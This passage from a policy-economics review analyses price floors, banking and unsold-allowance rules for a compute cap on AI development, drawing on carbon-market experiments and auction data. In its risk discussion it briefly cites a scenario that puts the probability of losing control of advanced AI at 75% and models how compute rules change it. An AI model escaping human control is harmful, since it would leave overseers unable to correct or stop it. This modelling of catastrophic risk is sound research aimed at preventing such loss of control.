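Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list catastrophic risk among the harms from AI, alongside higher electricity and water prices, lost jobs, privacy risks and several others. These harms grow differently as compute increases. For pollution from electricity use, each extra unit of compute probably does about as much damage as the last, because one industry contributes only a small share of total pollution. A price floor close to the damage per unit therefore makes sense for an energy scheme such as Bornstein and Bedi's.

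FLOP may not be a sensible unit for some harms. *Position* (2026) objects to taxing FLOP to address job losses, and favours a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. If a model becomes twice as efficient, the FLOP tax on the same output halves, even though that output replaces just as much human work.

Catastrophic risk might have a threshold. Weitzman gives the example of a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. Suppose any total up to 125 units is safe and the 126th unit causes a catastrophe. A cap of 120 would prevent it. A price floor that cut use to 90 in a low-demand year would cost developers $105m without making anyone safer. A price ceiling of $5.5m would be far worse, because it would let developers use 145 units when demand is high, causing the catastrophe. In this case, the authority should keep the cap and have neither a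 floor nor a ceiling.

The answer changes if the authority doesn't know where the threshold is. Suppose it could be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, with equal probability, and crossing it would cost $500m (a very small figure for a catastrophe, chosen to match the example). Each unit in that range then has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, so it adds $5m of expected harm. This amount is the same for every unit in the range, even though all the actual harm would come from the one unit that crosses the threshold.

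In a low-demand year, the authority should remove the 20 units between 100 and 120, which are worth $60m to developers but have an expected harm of $100m. A $4m floor removes them, for a net gain of $40m. A $5m floor would also remove ten units that are certainly harmless, leaving society $5m worse off than it would be with no floor.

The floor matters much less if the catastrophe has a more realistic cost. At $10bn, each unit above 100 has an expected harm of $100m, but no unit in the example is worth more than $20m to a developer, so the authority should lower the cap to 100. A floor is useful for adjusting compute use when the harm from one more unit is near its market value, but if the harm is many times greater, the urgent problem is that the cap is too high.

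If developers used 120 units last year without a catastrophe and the threshold has not changed, the authority knows that using fewer units is safe, so a floor that reduces use below 120 has no safety benefit. But the threshold may fall, since better algorithms could let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute.

The case for a floor is strongest if every unit adds its own small risk, for example because each training run or month of operation is another chance of an accident. Gan describes how such risks add up. If the monthly hazard, the chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, is 1%, the cumulative hazard over a year is *H* = 0.12 and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), or about 11%. While the total risk is small, each unit adds almost the same amount of risk. With constant marginal harm of $5m, a $5m charge does better than the cap by $45m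 a year on average, and adding a $5m floor to the cap achieves half of that gain.

However, using less compute this year may not reduce risk in the long run. Gan separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of operating a model of a given strength. Slower development doesn't reduce the first danger, because the models eventually become just as strong. It increases the second, because each model stays in use longer before the next one arrives. Slowing down therefore helps only if people use the time well, such as for safety research.

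Gan quantifies this with a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. It covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of losing control of AI is 75%. One set of rules, based on the group's minimum shares for customers and safety research, reduces the share of compute for improving capabilities from 50% to 7.7% and lengthens the period to 30 months.

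If safety research achieves nothing, the rules raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Across ten versions of the model in which safety research works in different ways, the rules lower it by 15 to 71 points. These numbers depend on the scenario and are not forecasts, and Gan does not model a price floor. But the results suggest that the harm a floor prevents depends partly on what developers do with the compute they have left.

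Gan also applies Weitzman's contrast to AI. A rule that fixes how developers divide their compute also fixes when new capabilities arrive, but leaves the risk dependent on how well safety research works. If the authority limits the monthly hazard instead, the risk is fixed and the length of the delay depends on safety research. In the scenario, such a limit delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as expected, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A compute cap therefore gives the authority certainty about FLOP but leaves the danger uncertain. Limiting the danger directly would be closer to what the authority wants, but someone would have to measure it accurately.

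### If nobody knows the harm curve

Kang's *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) considers a regulator who knows the average harm per unit but not whether the harm is higher when demand is high or when demand is low. The regulator can use any schedule of payments and chooses the one with the best worst-case result. The best choice is to fix the quantity at the level where the average value of the last unit equals the average harm per unit.

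In the running example, with an average harm of $5m per unit, this gives a cap of 120 and no floor. In the worst case for a $5m floor, units do no harm in low-demand years and $10m of harm each in high-demand years. The floor then costs $105m in every low-demand year and prevents no harm. In the opposite case, with all the harm in low-demand years, the floor would gain $195m. Kang's regulator ignores that possibility because it judges each policy only by its worst case.

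If the regulator knows that units tend to do more harm when demand is low, the best policy becomes a charge equal to the average harm. An authority could therefore benefit from finding out whether developers neglect safety in years of low demand. Kang stresses that the result is limited as a recommendation because it assumes a regulator who has little information and cares only about the worst case. It also assumes that harm per unit doesn't rise with total use, which is questionable for catastrophic AI risk.

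A regulator may also know less than the developers do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites work by Guerreiro and co-authors showing that taxes fall short when developers have different beliefs about risk. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a developer that learns privately about a technology's dangers and always wants to develop it further than the regulator would. The regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn or how quickly. The policy that does best in the worst case charges an entry fee, charges nothing for each further step of development, and sets a hard limit on how far development can go.

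Without a charge on each step, the developer responds as much as possible to bad news. If it becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too. The hard limit protects against false confidence. A developer that sees no disaster may become just optimistic enough to continue, although the regulator would stop with the same beliefs. A constant tax on each step doesn't prevent this, and the resulting harm can be unlimited.

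A price floor is a charge on each unit, so this result counts against it. But the model has only one developer and leaves out the good and bad years for demand that are the reason for the floor in the running example. The result is better evidence for keeping a firm upper limit than for rejecting a floor below it. The limit can change over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) finds that the best worst-case policy is a limit on how fast a developer can scale up, which the regulator tightens or loosens as it learns more.

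An authority that can't draw the whole harm curve can still set an upper limit on the floor. If marginal harm rises with use and is unrelated to demand, the floor should be no higher than marginal harm at the cap, because a binding floor reduces use to a level where marginal harm is lower. If the cap is 120 units and the authority's best estimate of the harm from the 120th unit is $5m, it can rule out a $6m floor without estimating the rest of the curve.

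The authority can also work out what a floor would cost. In a low-demand year, a floor of *f* million dollars (between 2 and 8) removes computing worth 5(*f*² − 4) million dollars to developers. A $3m floor removes ten units worth $25m in total, so it is justified if those units would have done at least $2.5m of harm each on average. Judging whether they would is much easier than estimating the shape of the whole curve, and if the authority gets it wrong, the loss is at most $25m.

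The damage from a ceiling has no comparable limit, because the extra units could be the ones that cause a catastrophe. An authority that knows little about the harm can therefore reasonably try a low floor, but it should not promise unlimited extra allowances at any price.

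## Allowing for saved allowances and investment

The calculations so far assume that every allowance expires at the end of the year. Many carbon markets let firms save unused allowances for later, which economists call banking. If developers can do this, the price of an allowance today depends partly on what they expect it to be worth next year. A price floor can then raise the price even in a year when the market price is above the floor.

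### A floor below today's price

Suppose demand is low this year and is equally likely to be high or low next year. The authority auctions 120 allowances each year. If nobody saved any, an allowance would cost $2m this year and an average of $5m next year, so a developer could profit by buying now and holding. If developers save *x* allowances, this year's price rises to 2 + 0.1*x* million dollars and next year's average price falls to 5 − 0.1*x*. Ignoring interest, they stop saving more when the two prices are equal, at *x* = 15. An allowance then costs $3.5m this year, and next year it costs $6.5m if demand is high or $0.5m if demand is low.

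Now add a reserve price of $2m at both auctions. It is well below this year's $3.5m, but it would prevent the fall to $0.5m next year. The average price next year becomes

½(8 − 0.1*x*) + ½ × 2 = 5 − 0.05*x*.

Setting this equal to 2 + 0.1*x* gives *x* = 20 and a price of $4m this year. Without the $2m reserve price, the price would be $3.5m, so the reserve price makes a difference even though the auction clears above it.

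The floor also reduces this year's computation from 105 units to 100. If demand is low again next year, the authority withholds 20 allowances, and developers use 220 units over the two years instead of 240. If demand is high, they use all their saved allowances, and the two-year total is still 240. Without banking, a $2m floor would not have reduced computation, because the price in a low-demand year would already have been $2m.

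None of this happens if demand is high this year. Allowances then cost $8m, and even a $5m floor would raise next year's average price to only $6.5m, so nobody saves them.

### Salant, Shobe and Uler's model

Salant, Shobe and Uler (2022), in *The effects of "nonbinding" price floors*, call this effect "action at a distance" and prove that it can occur in any market for a storable good. They mention a 2013 newspaper report that blamed China's minimum rice price of $420 a tonne for high market prices of about $600.

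They test a simpler version in the laboratory. In Salant, Shobe and Uler (2023), *The effects of seemingly nonbinding price floors*, traders hold 40 units of a good in the first period, and the government auctions eight more in the second. If consumers buy *Q* units, the price is 2(100 − *Q*) in the first period. In the second, it is 2(130 − *Q*) or 2(70 − *Q*), with equal probability. Traders care only about their average profit, so they save until the first price equals the average later price. With *x* units saved and a hard floor of *f*, this means

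2(100 − (40 − *x*)) = ½ × 2(130 − (8 + *x*)) + ½ × max(*f*, 2(70 − (8 + *x*))).

Without a floor, the equation reduces to 120 + 2*x* = 184 − 2*x*. Traders save 16 units, the first price is 152, and the later price is 212 or 92. A floor of 92 or less therefore does nothing. A higher floor replaces the low price in the equation, which gives

*x* = *f*/6 + 2/3,

and a first price of *f*/3 + 121⅓. With a hard floor of 128, traders save 22 units and the first price is 164, although the floor is below even the original price of 152. If demand then turns out to be low, consumers buy only six units at 128 and the government has to buy 24, three times as many as it auctioned.

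If the government sets a soft floor of 128 as a reserve price, it can withhold only the eight units it meant to auction. Traders then save 18 units, the first price is 156, and the later price can fall to 104. Hard and soft floors have the same effect up to 104. Raising the reserve price above that changes nothing because the government has already withheld all eight units.

A hard floor set above the initial market price can even push that price higher than the floor itself. By the same formula, a floor of 170 would raise the price from 152 to 178. Salant and colleagues also show in an appendix that their main conclusions hold if traders dislike risk.

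### The laboratory test

In 2018, Salant and colleagues ran five treatments with 300 students at the University of Maryland. Each treatment had six sessions of ten students, who traded "grain" and sold it to computerised consumers. Every session began with five rounds without a floor. The next five had, depending on the treatment, no floor, a hard or soft floor of 128, or a hard or soft floor of 68. The floor of 68 should have had no effect. The table gives averages for the last five rounds and includes a later follow-up treatment.

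| Treatment | Units saved, predicted | Units saved, measured | First price, predicted | First price, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 16 | 16.00 | 152 | 152.00 |
| Hard floor of 128 | 22 | 18.73 | 164 | 157.47 |
| Soft floor of 128 (reserve price) | 18 | 16.43 | 156 | 152.87 |
| Hard floor of 68 | 16 | 13.90 | 152 | 147.80 |
| Soft floor of 68 (reserve price) | 16 | 15.33 | 152 | 150.67 |
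| Follow-up: soft floor of 128 (limited buy-back) | 18 | 15.33 | 156 | 150.67 |

The high hard floor raised savings and the first price, as predicted, but by less than half the predicted amount. The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. If the floor had no effect, a difference in savings at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The groups that received this floor had already saved one unit more than the no-floor groups in the first five rounds, although that difference was not statistically significant. The effect was still significant in a regression that controlled for each student's savings at the end of those rounds. Savings under the low hard floor, which should have had no effect, were 2.1 units below the no-floor average. That difference was not significant either, but it is almost as large as the 2.7-unit effect of the high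 floor.

The high soft floor had no significant effect on savings or the first price, possibly because students misunderstood the auction. When demand was low, nobody should have paid the reserve price of 128, but students bought an average of 4.67 of the eight units. According to Salant and colleagues, they could then sell grain for only about 107. A student who expected others to make this mistake would have good reason to save less, since more grain would reach the market later. Students bought less as they gained experience, but they faced low demand only two or three times after the reserve price took effect.

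The follow-up in March 2023, with 60 more students, removed this difficulty. It replaced the reserve price with a computerised buyer that offered to buy up to eight units at 128. In theory this should work exactly like the reserve price, but again neither savings nor the first-period price rose. The students seem to have missed a chance to make money by saving more grain. They sold it for about 151 in the first period, while the later price averaged about 168 (119 when demand was low and 216 when it was high).

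When demand was low, both soft floors raised the later price, which averaged 98 without a floor, 107 with the reserve price and 119 with the limited buy-back. Withholding or buying grain therefore affected the price directly, but students didn't save more in anticipation of this.

### What this means for reserve prices

An earlier experiment had found the opposite. *Price and Quantity "Collars" for Stabilizing Emissions Allowance Prices* (Holt and Shobe 2015; journal version 2016) studied remedies for low prices in the European carbon market. Raising the reserve price raised the market price, even when the market price stayed above the reserve throughout the session.

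Salant and colleagues think that the two experiments differ too much for a useful comparison. Holt and Shobe's sessions lasted 30 periods, and the supply of new allowances declined on a schedule that participants knew in advance. Participants therefore had a strong reason to save allowances regardless of the price floor. They could also expect that unsold allowances might disappear permanently. These features make the experiment resemble a real carbon market more closely than a two-period grain game does, but the design also included a price ceiling, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reserve price.

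Holt and Shobe found that a reserve price combined with a soft ceiling improved the market's performance. A rule that adjusted auction volumes according to how many allowances firms had saved did not improve it, and under some versions of the rule the market performed worse than with no intervention. They advise caution in applying these results elsewhere.

California's carbon auctions offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. Before 2016, they sold out at prices above the reserve, according to Salant and colleagues. A lawsuit by the state's Chamber of Commerce then threatened to end the programme, and all five auctions from the start of 2016 to early 2017 cleared at the reserve price with allowances left over. The state's supreme court declined to hear the case in June 2017, the legislature extended the programme to at least 2030, and prices rose above the reserve again.

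Salant and colleagues conclude that the lawsuit temporarily stopped the floor from affecting saving. But the lawsuit also threatened to make every saved allowance worthless, which would have given firms a reason to stop saving even without a floor. The episode shows that expectations about the future affect today's price, but not how much of that effect came from the floor.

An authority should therefore count on a reserve price to remove only the allowances it withholds. If it wants less computation this year, it shouldn't rely on next year's reserve price to persuade developers to save allowances. A hard floor has better experimental support, but the government might have to buy back many more allowances than it sells. Salant and colleagues suggest a limited buy-back as a middle course, because the limit can exceed the number of allowances auctioned. Their follow-up tested only a buy-back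 equal to that number, so we don't know whether a larger one would change behaviour.

### Why a floor encourages investment

Firms can also respond to the prospect of higher prices by finding ways to need fewer allowances. *Investment Incentives in Tradable Emissions Markets with Price Floors* (Cason, Stranlund and de Vries, 2023) models firms that can pay a fixed amount for equipment that makes emission cuts cheaper. A firm that emits *q* units pays *b* + *u* − *cq* to cut one more unit, where *b* differs between firms, *u* is a random shock that affects them all, and *c* is a constant. The equipment reduces *b* by a fraction *β*.

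At an allowance price of *p*, a firm emits until the cost of the next cut equals *p*. Investing reduces its emissions by *βb*/*c* units, and each of these units frees an allowance worth *p*. The average gain from investing is therefore

*βb* × E(*p*)/*c*,

where E(*p*) is the average price the firm expects. Firms invest if this gain covers the cost of the equipment, so those with the highest *b* invest first.

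A price floor cuts off the lowest possible allowance prices and so raises the average. Investment by some firms normally lowers the allowance price, which makes investment less attractive to others. This still happens when the price is above the floor, but the average price remains higher than it would be without a floor, so more firms invest.

Cason and colleagues tested this in 11 markets of eight students each. Five markets had no floor, and six had a hard floor of 70. In each of up to 16 periods, students decided whether to invest 200 experimental dollars, learned the size of the shock, and traded allowances. The model predicted that four students in each market would invest without a floor and seven would invest with one.

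Without a floor, the average number of investors was mostly between four and five. It was higher with a floor but stayed below seven, so the effect was smaller than predicted. Still, all but one of the floor markets had at least as much investment as every market without a floor. The additional investment came mainly from firms with fairly low costs, for which the equipment would not have been worth buying without a floor. With a floor, the average price rose from 49.7 to 81.7, and emissions fell from 177.6 units to 153.9, against a cap of 184.

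The floor played an unusually large role in this experiment. If seven firms had invested as predicted, the market price without a floor would never have risen above 45, so a floor of 70 would always have set the price. A floor that is expected to set the price only in some years should have a smaller effect on investment. The floor also raised firms' combined spending on emission cuts and equipment from 1,906 to 2,864 experimental dollars. Cason and colleagues calculate that this increase was worthwhile if each unit of emissions did more than about 40 experimental dollars of harm.

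The same reasoning applies to compute. If allowances expire each year, a change that saves a developer ten of them a year is worth $50m a year on average. A floor of $5m per allowance raises that average to $65m, because the saving is then worth $50m instead of $20m when demand is low. If the change costs $60m a year, the developer makes the change only if there is a floor.

### When cheaper compliance means stronger models

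In Cason and colleagues' experiment, the investment was good for the environment because it helped firms emit less. But an AI developer that needs fewer FLOP for the same result can use its allowances to build a stronger model instead. The price floor may therefore encourage the algorithmic progress that weakens the cap.

Suppose a new method doubles what developers can achieve with each FLOP. If they value the results as before, and we leave aside their savings on chips and electricity, the *Q*th unit of compute is now worth 40 − 0.4*Q* million dollars when demand is high and 28 − 0.4*Q* when it is low. The table gives averages across high-demand and low-demand years. The last column shows the compute developers would have needed to get the same results with the old method.

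| Policy and method | Units of compute used | Equivalent units with the old method |
|---|---|---|
| No floor, old method | 120 | 120 |
| $5m floor, old method | 105 | 105 |
| No floor, new method | 85 | 170 |
| $5m floor, new method | 72.5 | 145 |

If developers would have found the new method anyway, the floor reduces what they achieve from the equivalent of 170 units to 145. If they found it only because of the floor, the floor raises what they achieve from the equivalent of 120 units to 145. In that case, an authority that counted only FLOP would report a 40% drop in computation while developers built stronger models.

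The floor also gives developers a reason to keep improving efficiency after the first improvement. Without a floor, the new method leaves more allowances than developers want, so the price drops to zero and using fewer FLOP no longer saves them money on allowances. With a $5m floor, each further unit they avoid using still saves them $5m.

The first case seems more likely, because developers already have to pay for chips and electricity, and algorithms have improved quickly without any allowance price. A floor probably still restrains capabilities, though by less than the fall in FLOP suggests. This is a judgment about AI developers that Cason and colleagues' experiment can't test.

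The authority can direct some of the investment towards safety by using Christoph's risk weights. A developer that improves its safeguards enough to lower the weight on a 100-unit run from 1 to 0.9 saves ten allowances. A more efficient algorithm could also save it ten allowances, and the price floor supports the value of both savings equally. To favour safeguards, the authority could reduce the number of FLOP each new allowance covers as the industry's algorithms improve. A developer would then gain from efficiency only while its algorithms were more efficient than the industry average, but it would keep the benefit of better safeguards.

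### How much saving to allow

Banking turns a yearly cap into a limit on the total over several years. Suppose demand is low this year, the floor is $5m, and developers may save as much as they like. They buy all 120 allowances, use 90 and save 30. If demand is high next year, they use 150 allowances, which is 25% above the yearly cap. Without banking, the authority would have withheld those 30 allowances this year and developers could never have used them.

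This may be acceptable if the 150th unit does little more harm than the 120th. It would be a disaster if the 126th unit caused a catastrophe, as in the threshold example. Let *K* be the yearly cap and *H* the most computation that the authority will accept in any one year. The number of saved allowances, *S*, should satisfy

*S* ≤ *H* − *K*.

With a threshold just above 125 units, developers could save no more than five allowances between them.

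A reserve price requires a second limit. Saved allowances are like free ones, because the authority can't withhold them. To keep the price at the floor *f* in the weakest year it wants to prepare for, the authority needs

*S* ≤ *D*(*f*) − *G*,

where *D*(*f*) is again that year's demand at the floor price and *G* the number of free allowances. In the very weak year described earlier, developers wanted only 50 allowances at $5m. If the authority gives away 30, they can bring no more than 20 saved allowances into that year. An authority willing to accept 150 units in one year would therefore have to limit savings to 20 rather than 30.

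It shouldn't go much below the smaller of the two limits without a reason. *Emission Market Design*, an experimental study of California's rules, found that tight limits on how many allowances a trader could own substantially reduced banking. This made the market less liquid and less efficient, and prices varied more. A limit on what developers carry into the next year is less restrictive than a limit on what they own at any time, so it may do less damage.

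With compute, unlike with carbon, the authority also has a reason to let saved allowances lose value. At the rate of progress Epoch AI estimated, one FLOP next year will achieve the same as 2.8 FLOPs today. To keep the cap equally strict, the authority would have to reduce it from 120 allowances to about 42, and 30 saved allowances would then increase the available total by 70%. Requiring 2.8 old allowances in place of one new one would remove the advantage that old allowances gain from this progress. But in the running example, it would also end saving, because a $2m allowance bought this year would be worth only about $1.8m on average next year.

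Banking creates another problem for an allowance reserve. Salant and colleagues point out that if traders expect the price to jump once the reserve runs out, they will rush to buy all of it. Suppose the authority offers 12 extra allowances at $6.8m and developers expect a price of $16.8m next year. They will buy all 12 now and save them, leaving none for the shortage. The authority can prevent this by making reserve allowances valid only in the year it sells them.

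### Removing a floor

Salant and colleagues warn that removing a price floor can affect the price of allowances even when they trade well above the floor. To judge whether the floor matters, a government would need to compare it with the lowest price the market might later reach without one. In their model, the first price is 164, well above the floor of 128, but without the floor the price could later fall to 92.

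The effect of removing the hard floor also depends on when the government announces it. If the government announces the removal in the first period, traders save 16 units instead of 22 and the price falls from 164 to 152. If it waits until demand has turned out to be low, traders have already saved 22 units and the price falls to 80, which is lower than the 92 they would have received if the government had never promised a floor.

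A late announcement in the compute example would also cause a surge in computation. Suppose developers saved 30 allowances because they trusted the $5m floor. Demand is low again the next year, and the authority auctions all 120 new allowances without warning and without a reserve price. The price drops to zero and developers use 140 units, compared with 90 if the authority had kept the promised floor. An authority should therefore announce that it will remove the floor before the auction at which developers start buying allowances to save for the period without one. If it has to act later, it could offer to buy back saved allowances at the old floor price.

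Even with good notice, removing a floor increases computation unless the authority also reduces supply. In the earlier example, the floor is $2m, allowances trade at $4m and developers save 20 of them. If the authority announces before this year's auction that it is abolishing the floor, the price falls to $3.5m and this year's use rises from 100 units to 105. The authority could prevent this by auctioning 110 allowances this year instead of 120. Developers would then save ten and still use 100 units, and the price would stay at $4m. The two-year total would be 230 units, the same as the average with the floor, but it would no longer fall to 220 if demand stayed low.

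## Deciding what happens to unsold allowances

With a $5m reserve price, the authority in the running example withholds 30 of its 120 allowances in a low-demand year. The effect on computation over several years depends on whether anyone can use those 30 later.

### Cancelling, returning or reserving them

Suppose demand is low this year and high next year, and developers cannot save what they buy. If the authority cancels the 30 unsold allowances, it auctions 120 next year as usual, and they sell for $8m each. Developers use 90 units this year and 120 next year, for a total of 210, which is 30 less than without a floor.

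The authority could instead add the 30 unsold allowances to next year's auction. Developers want 150 allowances at $5m each in a high-demand year, and 150 are now for sale, so they buy and use them all. The two-year total is 240 units, the same as with no floor, so the floor has only moved 30 units of computation from the low-demand year to the high-demand one.

The authority could also put the 30 in a reserve and sell them only if the price reaches a trigger, such as the $6.8m ceiling used earlier. It would then sell 12 next year and keep 18 for a later shortage.

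| Treatment of the 30 allowances | Price next year (high demand) | Units used next year | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, so none are withheld | $8m | 120 | 240 |
| Cancelled | $8m | 120 | 210 |
| Returned to the next auction | $5m | 150 | 240 |
| Placed in a reserve that opens at $6.8m | $6.8m | 132 | 222 |

If demand is low again next year, returning the allowances makes no immediate difference. The authority offers 150, sells 90 and has 60 left over. This stock grows by 30 in every low-demand year and shrinks by 30 in every high-demand year until it is gone. If the two kinds of year are equally likely, the authority has an average of about 63 unsold allowances after ten years and 137 after forty. Cancelling would have removed an average of 150 and 600. Cancelling therefore cuts supply by an average of 12.5% of all the allowances issued, however long the scheme runs, whereas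 returning them cuts it by about 5% over ten years and 3% over forty, and the percentage keeps shrinking.

A reserve behaves differently because its trigger price is above the floor. It takes in 30 allowances in a low-demand year but releases only 12 in a high-demand year, so after ten years it holds more than 90 on average. Developers use less compute as long as these allowances stay in the reserve. But in the breakthrough year described earlier, the authority would have to release all 90, and developers would use 210 units under a nominal cap of 120.

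Returning the allowances is sometimes the better policy. A cap whose unsold allowances come back at $5m works much like a $5m charge, so the earlier comparison between a charge and a cap applies. In the high-demand year, returning the 30 allowances is $36m better than cancelling them with the flatter harm curve, and $22.5m worse with the steeper one. That risk could be reasonable in an energy scheme, but not in a safety scheme where the 126th unit might cause a catastrophe.

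Compute allowances also become more powerful while the authority holds them. If Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress is right, 30 allowances returned after two years would let developers do what would have taken 240 when the authority withheld them. Carbon allowances don't have this problem, so a compute scheme has a stronger reason to cancel unsold allowances.

The authority can cancel only the allowances it still has. In this example, if developers could save without limit, they would buy the other 30 allowances and save them, leaving the authority none to cancel. They would do this because an allowance that costs $5m this year would be worth an average of $6.5m next year, when the price would be either $8m or $5m. If developers could save only five allowances, the authority would withhold and cancel 25.

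### What three carbon markets did

The table lists some of the auctions in which a minimum price left allowances unsold.

| Auction | Minimum price | Offered | Unsold | Treatment of unsold allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGGI, December 2010 | $1.86 | About 43.4m | About 19.5m | States do not intend to offer them again |
| RGGI, June 2011 | $1.89 | 42.0m | 29.5m | States do not intend to offer them again |
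| RGGI, December 2011 | $1.89 | 43.0m | 15.7m | States do not intend to offer them again |
| California and Québec, February 2026 | $27.94 | 61.5m | 0.2m | Can return to a later auction |
| New Zealand, all four auctions of 2025 | NZ$68 | 6.0m | 6.0m | Lapsed at the end of the year |
| New Zealand, June 2026 | NZ$71 | 2.6m | 2.6m | Can return to a later auction in 2026 |

RGGI, the market of the north-eastern US states, is the clearest case of a price floor that permanently removed allowances. The broker Evolution Markets reported that only 55% of the allowances in the December 2010 auction sold. In June 2011, only 30% sold. Winning bids that June ranged from $1.89 to $7.40, according to Business NH Magazine, so a few firms bid almost four times the minimum while most of the allowances went unsold. Business NH Magazine's *RGGI Results In* (2011) reported that the share of allowances sold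 recovered to 63% in the last auction of the period.

RGGI's *Distribution of First Control Period (2009-2011) CO2 Allowances* (2017) states that the states do not intend to offer the unsold allowances again, except that New Hampshire may convert some of them into allowances for the cost containment reserve. RGGI sells from this reserve when bids exceed a trigger price. In March 2026, the trigger was $18.22, and RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* (2026) records that firms bought the entire reserve of over 7.8 million allowances. The auction still cleared at $24.99. An allowance that a state moves into such a reserve could therefore return to the market in a year when firms are most eager to use it.

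RGGI has since added a rule that lets states reduce supply before the auction price falls to the reserve price. If the price in a 2026 auction is below $8.41, the states can withhold up to 7.28 million allowances, although the reserve price is only $2.69. Neither price limited supply in the June 2026 auction, where all 18.3 million allowances sold at $35.00, 13 times the reserve price (RGGI 2026).

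California and Québec hold back unsold allowances and may sell them later. California's regulation has traditionally allowed them back into auctions in limited amounts after two consecutive sales above the reserve price, and has moved those unsold for more than two years into a price containment reserve. The August 2026 joint auction still included some allowances from earlier years, dated 2017 and 2024, according to the California Air Resources Board's *August 2026 Joint Auction #48 Summary Results Report* (2026). The dates alone don't show how many of these had failed to sell before.

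The February 2026 auction shows why an authority should count unsold allowances instead of looking at the price. The auction settled at its reserve price of $27.94, according to the *CA-QC Joint Auction Summary Results Report* (2026) from Québec's environment ministry. Yet all 54,975,757 allowances for current use sold, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California and Quebec release summary results from 46th joint cap-and-invest allowance auction*. Only 218,750 of the 6,481,750 allowances dated 2029 went unsold. The reserve price therefore kept almost no allowances off the market, though it may have made some firms bid more than they otherwise would have.

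The price of current allowances then rose from May to August by $3.67, to $32.48. The August auction was the fifth in a row to sell out (Jones, 2026, *California’s latest cap-and-invest auction reflects growing market confidence and progress towards linkage*). Firms can save the allowances they buy, so they may not use them all this year.

### New Zealand's failed auctions

New Zealand combines the two treatments. Unsold units can return to a later auction in the same year, as the Ministry for the Environment explains in *ETS Auctions and how to buy New Zealand Emissions Units (NZUs)*, but they lapse if they are still unsold after the year's last auction. Units have often gone unsold. *Previous Govt To Blame For ETS Auction Failure*, an industry group's press release published by Scoop, reports that all four auctions in 2023 failed, one in March 2024 sold part of its units for NZ$190m, and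 the one in June 2024 attracted no bids.

In 2025, the New Zealand government offered 1.5 million new emissions units each quarter and sold none. The September auction contained 4.5 million units, including 3 million left from March and June, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *New Zealand Emissions Trading Scheme interim auction monitor report* (2025). Nobody bid at the NZ$68 minimum, and the December auction also had no participants. interest.co.nz's *NZ ETS Carbon Auctions 2025* (2025) reports that units were trading privately for NZ$41.70 the day before the December auction, 39% below the minimum.

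These failures removed 6 million ordinary units from supply. Adding up the ordinary unsold units from all four auctions gives 15 million, but that counts units carried over from one auction to the next several times. The official notice in Xpansiv's *June 2025 Auction Results* (2025) lists 10.1 million unsold units, of which 7.1 million were in a cost containment reserve that would have opened only at NZ$193. The other 3 million included 1.5 million carried over from March. No Right Turn's *Climate Change* (2025), a post on a political blog, gives the 6 million figure and adds the 7.1 million reserve units, which also lapsed. The reserve price was far above the market price, so the loss of those units did not tighten the market that year.

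The pattern continued in 2026 with smaller auctions of 1.3 million units each. Kivi (2026), in *Bidders no-show at carbon auction*, reported that the March auction had no bidders and that units were trading 35% below the minimum price. In June, the authority offered the unsold March units along with the new ones, at a minimum of NZ$71, and received no bids, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *New Zealand Emissions Trading Scheme Interim Auction Monitor Report* (2026).

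A reserve price could stop new supply here but could not hold up the market price, because firms can use units they already own or buy more from forest owners. This is the problem of saved and free allowances on a large scale. Cancelling unsold units will matter once firms have used enough of their stock to need new ones. In March 2026, Carbon News reported that the price had recovered from its collapse in late 2025 and attributed the recovery to scarcity rather than confidence in the government's settings.

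People in New Zealand disagree about the cause. No Right Turn accuses the National-led government of destroying confidence in climate policy. The Climate Forestry Association, whose members sell carbon units, blames the Climate Change Commission and the previous Labour government. If buyers fear that the government will abandon or weaken the scheme, a higher minimum price will not bring them to the auctions.

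An earlier New Zealand auction failed for a different reason. A fund manager told the NZ Herald that the auction could succeed only if all the bids cleared above the reserve price. Such a rule can withhold far too many allowances. In the running example, developers would pay at least $5m for 90 allowances in a low-demand year, but an authority that insisted on selling all 120 at that price or none would sell none. It should sell the 90 and withhold the other 30.

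### Europe's market stability reserve

The European Union's market stability reserve withholds allowances based on the number that firms already hold. Each year the European Commission calculates the number in circulation, meaning those available to firms but not yet surrendered. Rules adopted in 2023 determine how this number affects auctions over the twelve months from September.

| Allowances in circulation | Effect on auctions |
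|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | The reserve takes 24% of the number in circulation (12% after 2030) |
| 833 million to 1,096 million | The reserve takes the excess over 833 million |
| 400 million to 833 million | None |
| Fewer than 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

The reserve will take in 190,494,202 allowances between September 2026 and August 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (2026). Under the rule in the table, this implies about 1.02 billion allowances were in circulation.

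The 2023 rules also fixed a fault in the earlier design, which withheld from auction 24% of all allowances in circulation as soon as the total passed 833 million. One additional allowance in circulation could therefore reduce auctions by 200 million. When the total was near the threshold, firms had to guess which side it would land on. Now the intake rises from zero when the total is 833 million to 263 million, or 24% of the total, when it is 1,096 million, so there is no jump at either threshold.

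If the reserve only stored allowances, it would delay emissions without reducing the total. A separate cancellation rule makes the reduction permanent. Changes made in 2018 required the EU, from 2023, to cancel all allowances in the reserve above the number auctioned in the previous year. A 2023 revision fixed the threshold at 400 million (Eunews, 2026). The EU has cancelled more than 3 billion allowances since then.

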